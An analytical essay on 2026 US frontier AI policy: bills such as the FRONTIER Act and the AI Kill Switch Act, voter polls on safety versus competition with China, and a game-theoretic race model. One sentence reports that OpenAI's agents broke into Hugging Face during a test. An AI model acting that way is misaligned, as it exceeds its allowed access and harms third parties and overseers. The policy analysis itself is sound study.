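Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act would both place a new office in the Commerce Department, use the 10^26 threshold and concentrate on weapons and cyber attacks. Romney put American dominance in the title and found four co-sponsors. Obernolte and Trahan put risk first in the FRONTIER Act and found more. This suggests that a bill about AI developers no longer needs a security title to attract Republicans. It doesn't prove that safety is the better argument, because the FRONTIER Act is lighter, its sponsors had more time,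 and models had become much more capable since 2024.

### The Accord, the election and the November redraft

The administration did not support a law in response to the attacks. It had already told the Utah Senate in February that a Republican's bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That bill, which required public safety plans and incident reports, died in the state Senate.

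On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies accepted internal and external auditors of their safety measures. The accord is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so a company that ignored its promise would not break the law. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, though the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Signing it may have made it harder for the companies to argue that outside audits are unworkable.

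The Democrats' victory on 3 November changed who will write the next bill. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills.

Some of the new proposals go much further than the FRONTIER Act. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists to oversee it. In early December Sanders said AI development should count as a national emergency. This is a securitising move, but the threat he names is the AI industry, not a foreign state.

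Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. The bill would have a security department enforce a rule about models that escape control. Legislators can easily combine arguments about national security and loss of control when they want an agency that can act fast.

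Which committee handles such bills could matter as much as their contents. According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to investigate incidents quickly when AI systems malfunction, which is a safety purpose, but its members say they also want to keep the American lead.

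Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would require more incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. On 19 November she published a summary of the new text, in which the biggest change is to pre-emption. The July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The summary proposes "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

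Somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter, which is not always obvious, since a state might require faster incident reports but exempt more companies. The industry would also lose the single rulebook it wants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because AI would spread faster and bring in more tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions.

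Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him. Their original bargain gave Democrats duties on developers and Republicans a single national standard, which Houchin had defended in June as a way to keep up with China. A federal floor would include those duties but let states add more. Republicans who joined for the sake of competition would then have to support the bill out of fear of what the models might do. So would Trump, unless Democrats offered him something else.

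## What voters and legislators say when safety is set against the race with China

Trump will accept guardrails only if the United States keeps its lead over China. Most American voters don't seem to insist on that. When pollsters make them choose between strict AI rules and staying ahead of China, more pick the rules, though the margin depends heavily on the question.

This is useful to a legislator who backs strict rules and expects opponents to invoke China. It is less useful for deciding whether to call a rule a safety measure or a security measure, because pollsters have rarely asked about the same rule under both names.

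### Wanting the lead and the rules

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Some 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, the figures were almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House that AI was a race the country had to win.

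People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this as a sign that the worry reflects people's general view of China, not anything about AI. If so, an argument about China can persuade voters who know little about the technology, but it probably won't help them judge a particular rule.

Public support for US leadership in AI looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew, a nonprofit funded largely by the Pew Charitable Trusts, asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Respondents chose from answers in words rather than numbers, and 43% said "extremely" or "very" important, 34% said "somewhat", and 22% said "not too" or "not at all". The first two groups total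 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so the surveys may differ less in the opinions they found than in what they count as strong support.

Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% gave one of the two strongest answers, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. The gap by age was wider, at 56% of those over 65 and 26% of those under 30. Pew also found that only 12% of Americans think the United States is ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% think China is ahead and a third aren't sure. Few Americans therefore share the assumption behind a common argument against regulation, that it would squander the country's lead.

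Many people want speed and restraint at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS survey of 2,051 adults, run with the polling firm YouGov from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. More of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and very few wanted to stop development completely. These answers contradict each other only if slowing down at home would let China pull ahead, and CBS didn't ask people whether they believed that.

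Competition with China ranks fairly low when people judge it alongside other goals for AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition, but most people in both parties wanted human control.

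*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor in March, reported a similar ranking. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists, paid for the poll. AI puts its members' jobs at risk, and they want copyright protection, which the poll also found strong support for. The AP-NORC ranking still makes the result believable. But people can call both goals important without trading one for the other, so a ranking doesn't show what they would give up.

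### Making voters choose

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, an American polling firm. Between 3 and 7 April 2026, it asked whether they would support stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. A majority said they would. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured stricter rules than opposed them.

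The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025. That time the downside of stricter rules was that American companies would be less competitive globally, and majorities in each party still chose the rules. In the same survey, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

Swartz names no outside client. Change Research (2025) described another of its national polls as part of an internal series that supplies data for its portal, so the firm probably paid for these polls itself.

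Other organisations have offered voters similar choices, and the margins have varied widely. Fox News hired a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to conduct two surveys together, and reported them in *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* presents a poll that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his commission on AI finished its work. RMG Research polled voters for Napolitan News Service (2026). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, gave its 2024 results to TIME, which published them in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

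| Survey | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious v fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024, 1,040 people (TIME) | A controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party chose caution |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% v 9% |
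| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% v 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026, 1,000 voters | The bigger risk is limited regulation | The bigger risk is strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 43% v 33% |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 voters | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% v 19% |

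Merely mentioning China in a poll question seems to change the answers little. Fox found almost the same split in December, when its question mentioned China, as in May, when it didn't, although the rest of the wording also differed. In May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest first.

Caution still came out ahead in the Napolitan survey, but its margin shrank to ten points. Voters there were told that strict rules "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". Fox's cautious option mentioned no drawback, and few people object to managing risks carefully. Napolitan's respondents were also choosing the bigger danger, not the policy they preferred, and about a quarter chose neither. Opponents of a bill will use something like the Napolitan wording, so its result is probably a better guide to how support holds up in a campaign.

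In a survey online by July 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit it. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader and asked again. Support for the fastest development rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits.

This is a sizeable shift. But people asked the same question again after hearing a warning may guess what the pollster wants, and no comparison group answered twice without the warning. The poll also measured the effect within minutes and included no opposing argument.

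### Safety testing and national security testing

Of these polls, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two names. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

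Support was highest when people chose between mandatory standards and no regulation at all, with only 8% preferring no regulation. When the institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release, 71% were in favour and 13% against. Support was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, which 59% supported and 23% opposed.

The security version was twelve points less popular. Among Republicans, whom security language is supposed to win over, 72% supported safety testing and 65% supported national security testing. The drop among Democrats was larger, from 72% to 56%.

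The two questions differed in more than the label, since one specified that tests would be mandatory and happen before release. A seven-point difference among the sample's roughly 339 Republicans is also not much more than chance could produce. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that security wording makes testing more popular with voters of either party.

A national security framing shifts a rule's support toward Republicans. Republicans and Democrats supported safety testing equally, but Republican support for national security testing was nine points higher than Democratic support. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). A Republican sponsor might find a national security rule easier to defend in a primary, even if it has fewer supporters overall.

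The institute wants binding rules and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels. Its questions tend to encourage agreement. For example, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the institute didn't tell them how one would work or what it would cost. Comparisons between questions are more reliable than the individual percentages, because any bias in the sample affects every question.

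AIPI's 2024 question suggests that security can also be an argument for caution. It described the cautious option as keeping tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose restraint and security together, and three quarters of each party did. In the same poll, 63% of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. The parties seem to differ little when the threat from an adversary is presented as a reason for a rule rather than a risk of adopting it.

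### Messages assigned by chance

Polls can't show that an argument changes anyone's mind, because people who find the China argument convincing may already have distrusted regulation. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly dividing people into groups, showing each group a different text, and then asking everyone the same question. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in party, age and everything else, so a large difference in their answers can be attributed to the text.

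In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in an early experiment of this kind. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report, describes how all participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second also read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official. A third read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. The fourth read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

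Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

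Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe also detected no effect from the message about staying ahead of China, possibly because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race. The experiment tested three messages on two statements, so the one clear result out of six could be a fluke, or people may have been reacting to Musk himself. The experiment concerned military spending and cooperation, not rules for developers, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

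More recent experiments have tested other arguments. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about AI's economic effects among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Neither varied whether a rule was about China or national security.

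The largest new experiment randomised the proposed policies rather than the messages used to promote them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, which Dynata ran in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, a method called a conjoint experiment. Each policy aimed either to protect people's safety from AI or to strengthen innovation, would be written by governments or technology firms, and would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

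Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure the effect of each one separately. A safety aim made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Both policies had the same aim in many pairs, but when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time, judging from these figures. That is a much smaller majority than the 80% in some polls, perhaps because people had to weigh the aim against other features.

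The United States, Britain and Germany had some of the strongest preferences for safety. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the preference was too weak to rule out chance. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. But the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most members of Congress belong to the first group, so they may be less cautious about AI than their voters.

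The experiment did not include competition with China, so it shows that respondents preferred safety to innovation as an aim, but not that they would still do so if innovation meant staying ahead of a rival. Only 56.5% of the Americans passed a fairly demanding attention check, though across the seven countries the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### Emails to state legislators

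In an experiment, Purdue University political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI in December 2021. The Schiffs recorded who clicked on the links, registered and attended.

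*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly varied two things in an email. The email contained either a story, expert information or, for comparison, only background about the think tank. It also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, while another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

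Legislators engaged 34% more with emails that told a story than with the comparison emails, and 28% more with emails that gave expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the comparison email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the other two. Legislators engaged equally with emails about competition and emails about ethics, regardless of party.

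This is the closest thing to a test on lawmakers of Samm Sacks's remark about the word "China", and the word didn't help. The evidence is limited, though. Clicking on a link takes almost no effort and doesn't commit anyone to a bill, and a legislator might open a story about China to argue with it. State legislators also have less to do with foreign policy than members of Congress. And in 2021 few of them had a settled opinion on AI, which according to Leicht is when a new argument should work best.

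*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It suggests four triggers that can turn AI into a partisan issue: differences in how the parties define the problem, which policy tools each side prefers, which interest groups take part, and which committees and specialists handle the subject. A sponsor who changes only a bill's description may address the first trigger but leaves the other three in place. The legislators who responded were fewer than 2% of the country's total, so the survey can't show which trigger matters most.

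### Why popular rules do not pass

Public support has not been enough to get Congress to require safety testing. In the AIPI survey of June 2026, voters preferred mandatory government review of powerful models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, days after Trump had chosen voluntary review. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would have barred states from regulating AI. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws matched that opinion, but Trump later went against it with an executive order targeting those laws.

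Voters may hold these views without acting on them. The 2026 election came after months of news about AI, but a voter who wants AI testing may care more about prices or a war. If a rule would cost a company billions, the company will care about it all year and pay people to track it.

Voters who agree on caution disagree about who should enforce it. In a December 2025 Fox News survey on who should regulate AI, 28% of respondents chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress who opposes a federal bill can therefore point out that more than half of respondents would rather leave the job to the companies or the states.

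CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators set their agendas in response to both local people and national politicians, and respond most to politically engaged partisans in their own states. Those partisans are not typical of the people who answer national polls.

Public attention to AI can influence what Congress discusses. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million tweets with messages from members of two Congresses. He found that the public's interest in AI tended to come before Congress's. On ethics, it did so only when the public was talking about the economy. This is evidence about which subjects members raise, not about whether they support AI rules.

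None of this isolates the effect of a security argument on a lawmaker's vote. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar members of Congress to hear that the same bill either protects the country from China or prevents accidents, then compare support between the two groups. The Schiffs' emails show that part of this is practical, but Congress has only 535 voting members, and party leaders influence many of their votes, so even a fairly large effect would be hard to tell from chance.

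## Whether the framing makes a race more dangerous

An argument about China might help pass AI rules but still do harm. If it convinces American and Chinese developers that they must not fall behind, both may take fewer precautions. This pressure, known as race dynamics, worries many of the people who originally wanted AI rules.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the worry as a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

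The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

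Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead and the enmity is 0.5. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that the follower values half as much as its own, which is also worth 0.3. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting corners, but it would gain if the leader chose a safety level above 0.6.

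If the enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so any chance of winning is better than conceding. If the leader keeps its precautions at 0.6, the follower will cut its own to just under 0.3 and win. The leader therefore has to come down to 0.3, where the follower could overtake only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, even though neither team's ability to build AI has changed.

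The same comparison gives the general rule. If the lead is Δ, the enmity is e and the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower and conceding is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Talk of rivalry may increase enmity because it presents the other side's success as a disaster. Chip controls may widen the US lead if they slow Chinese developers. The national security argument could do both, because its supporters use talk of rivalry to get chip controls adopted.

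| Change from the first example | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Talk doubles the enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Controls double the lead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Both of these happen | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Talk doubles the enmity, controls add a third to the lead | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The leader becomes more careful only if its lead grows by a larger percentage than the enmity does. Whether that has happened between the United States and China is hard to determine, because there is no unit for measuring either quantity.

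Armstrong and colleagues also average the danger over all the leads one team might have by chance. If the capabilities of two teams can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster at enmity 1 and about 42% at enmity 0.5. They think the technology mostly determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so people can do little to change it. But people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

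Their most surprising result is that the race would be safer if the two teams knew nothing about either team's capability, including their own. The chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50% at enmity 1, and from 42% to zero at enmity 0.5. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would be taking a definite risk for an uncertain gain by cutting them. This is awkward for governments, which want to know how good the other side's models are. The American testing centre evaluates Chinese models partly to find this out.

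In the model, adding a third or fourth team makes the race more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The danger then depends on the gap between the best team and the second best, whatever country they are from. If two American companies hold the top two places, weakening Chinese developers does not widen the leader's margin, and the rivalry that makes the leader careless is with the other American company. Chip controls help in the model only when a Chinese developer is the closest competitor or would otherwise become one.

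### What the model leaves out

The model is very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. They give every team the same enmity towards every other team, and they let the teams reach their final safety levels at once instead of reacting to each other over years. They leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also assume that everyone knows how risky a given shortcut is. Real developers disagree about that, and the least cautious may be the one who believes the risk is small.

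In the model, only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster. But in July 2026, when no developer had won, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A model that covered accidents during the race would have to include the precautions of every developer, even the ones far behind.

The model has no government in it either. In *ai arms race*, a discussion page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, one reader suggested adding a regulator. The reader also thought that teams might need some safety measures just to make their systems work, in which case precautions would slow them down less than the model assumes.

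A law that binds only one team can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how strict it is. In the first example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a law. If a law holds the leader at 0.8, the follower can win at just under 0.5, and would rather do so than concede. The winner is then less careful than without the law, which seems to support opponents of domestic rules. If the law holds the leader at 1, the follower wins at just under 0.7, which is safer than having no law. The country that passed the law loses the race in both cases.

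The argument about China depends most on the assumption that the leader uses its whole advantage for safety. The leader is assumed to do this because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A company or a government might instead use its advantage to get further ahead.

### Whether the race is an American story

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that Americans may be creating the race they fear. They think such a race would be dangerous because the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. The race model covers only loss of control.

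An AI race could lead to war partly because rivals would be uncertain of each other's strength. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and the tests for it are often poor. Two governments could each believe that they would win a war, or that they were about to lose the ability to deter one. Automated weapons would also give leaders less time to think in a crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so competition over AI would add to the dispute over the island, which could already start a war.

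Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy or tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors believe the story, that others may be exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

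The Chinese government's statements about its plans partly support them. Its AI+ plan doesn't refer to AGI. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in late 2025 and said it could make AI a "public good for the international community". The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country in a desperate race would be unlikely to sell its rival H200 chips.

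Other evidence points the opposite way. China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI years before the American chip controls, and the heads of several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. Xi's proposed organisation is also a bid for influence, since it would give China a central role in writing the rules. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators described the September summit as a sign that Washington feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in the global AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. These commentators have accepted the idea of a race, whoever thought of it first. If the Chinese government had a secret project to build superintelligence, it would not mention it in public documents.

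The evidence therefore suggests that China is competing for markets, influence and technical self-reliance, but it does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence. American politicians often treat the two as the same contest.

The stronger part of the charge is that the American story of a race with China could cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is called *Winning the Race*. These could weaken the position of a Chinese official who wanted developers to test models for longer before release, because a colleague could answer that the Americans have announced their goal and will not wait.

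It is much harder to show that the framing has made a race more dangerous. American chip controls arrived together with the speeches about China, and the controls badly hurt Chinese companies. Chinese officials and commentators complain mostly about the controls. If Beijing is reacting to the controls, talking less about China while still passing them would hardly reduce the enmity. There is also little evidence that the rhetoric affects Americans. For instance, a 2018 survey experiment by Zhang and Dafoe detected no effect from a message about staying ahead of China.

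### What defenders of the framing reply

#### The rivalry is real

Defenders of the framing say that American officials did not invent the rivalry and cannot end it by choosing gentler words. China and the United States disagree about Taiwan, trade and human rights, and each wants the stronger army. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, made a similar point after the leaders met in November, saying that the meeting would not change America's basic choice to compete strategically with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

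This is right, and in the model's terms enmity would be well above zero even if nobody in Washington ever mentioned AI. But critics can accept that and still object to raising enmity further. They can also say that ordinary rivalry doesn't require either country to build superintelligence quickly. The United States and China have competed in shipbuilding and electric cars for years without anyone concluding that the first to succeed would dominate the world.

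#### A lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because it could then "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of his plan. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of the technology with China and not to interfere in Chinese affairs, if China joined a regime to limit the technology's spread.

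The race model partly supports him, since a bigger lead allows more safety at any given level of enmity. But the belief that makes a lead seem so valuable, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, also raises enmity. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, so that even a small lead keeps growing until its holder can easily neutralise any opponent. Anyone who believes this must regard losing as almost the worst possible outcome, which in the model means an enmity close to 1.

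Ó hÉigeartaigh says the doctrine depends on several conditions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely, and he thinks it plausible that AI will reach that stage at some point. At least one prediction of the timing has been wrong. In an early pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. But in autumn 2026 Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, still thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*.

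Rendall and colleagues object to several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate or disarm a country with nuclear weapons, with consequences Americans could accept. A monopoly on superintelligence might also tempt a would-be dictator inside the United States. The government would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent systems would do what people want.

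That last criticism is a bit harsh, because the Action Plan did propose research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. But administration officials talk about keeping the lead. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*). The closest the administration has come to giving up any of the lead is its June 2026 executive order on voluntary early access to new models. If officials never give up part of the lead, it gives them no extra time for precautions.

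#### Deterrence restrains both sides

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, argue that great powers can deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter each other from launching missiles. A government that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage could sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and ultimately with strikes on data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would gain by rushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

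If the threat worked, it would remove the reason to rush. It also supports stressing national security, since governments would need their intelligence agencies and armed forces to watch AI projects and make the threat believable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivalry can be dangerous without deterrence. They compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, which would be an example of enmity of 1 or more.

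Rendall and colleagues are unsure that the threat would work. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine a president bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, so a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly. A threat that is believable only at the last moment is dangerous, because both sides have to guess when that moment has come.

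Deterrence also requires a government to know how capable its rival's systems are, because otherwise it can't threaten to stop the rival at a certain level of capability. In the race model, that knowledge makes both teams less careful. The model doesn't include sabotage, so it can't show whether deterrence would reduce the danger more than the knowledge increases it. But governments that spy on each other's laboratories and prepare to break into their computers are unlikely to build the trust that Armstrong and his colleagues recommended.

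### How China has responded to the chip controls

In the model, chip controls improve safety only if they increase the American lead, so China's response matters as much as the rules. The evidence is patchy because both governments exaggerate and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide which chips they use.

China's push to do without American chips is the response with the clearest evidence. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators broadly agree that more curbs will push companies towards self-sufficiency and an AI industry of their own. In November 2026, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

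Bessent's remark is hard to reconcile with licence records showing that companies had asked permission to sell China millions of chips. But applications are not firm orders, and suppliers had good reason to request large numbers in case a less friendly administration took over. Chinese officials may also have discouraged purchases.

If Bessent is right, that is evidence against the theory, held by David Sacks and Nvidia, that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The administration offered to sell, and China went on building its own. Liza Tobin would see this as confirmation that Beijing had always meant to replace American chips. But four years of controls may have convinced Beijing never to rely on American supplies again, in which case a later offer could not undo the damage. The first explanation supports the 2022 controls and the second counts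 against them, and the number of H200 orders can't show which is correct.

China has also threatened to retaliate with its own export controls. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. In November 2026 its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that month against new American rules on renting chips abroad (NDTV). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team and hold off on reimposing its rare earth controls, because reimposing them would destroy the trade truce. She thought China's priority was to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". So far the enmity has led to more threats and bargaining than action.

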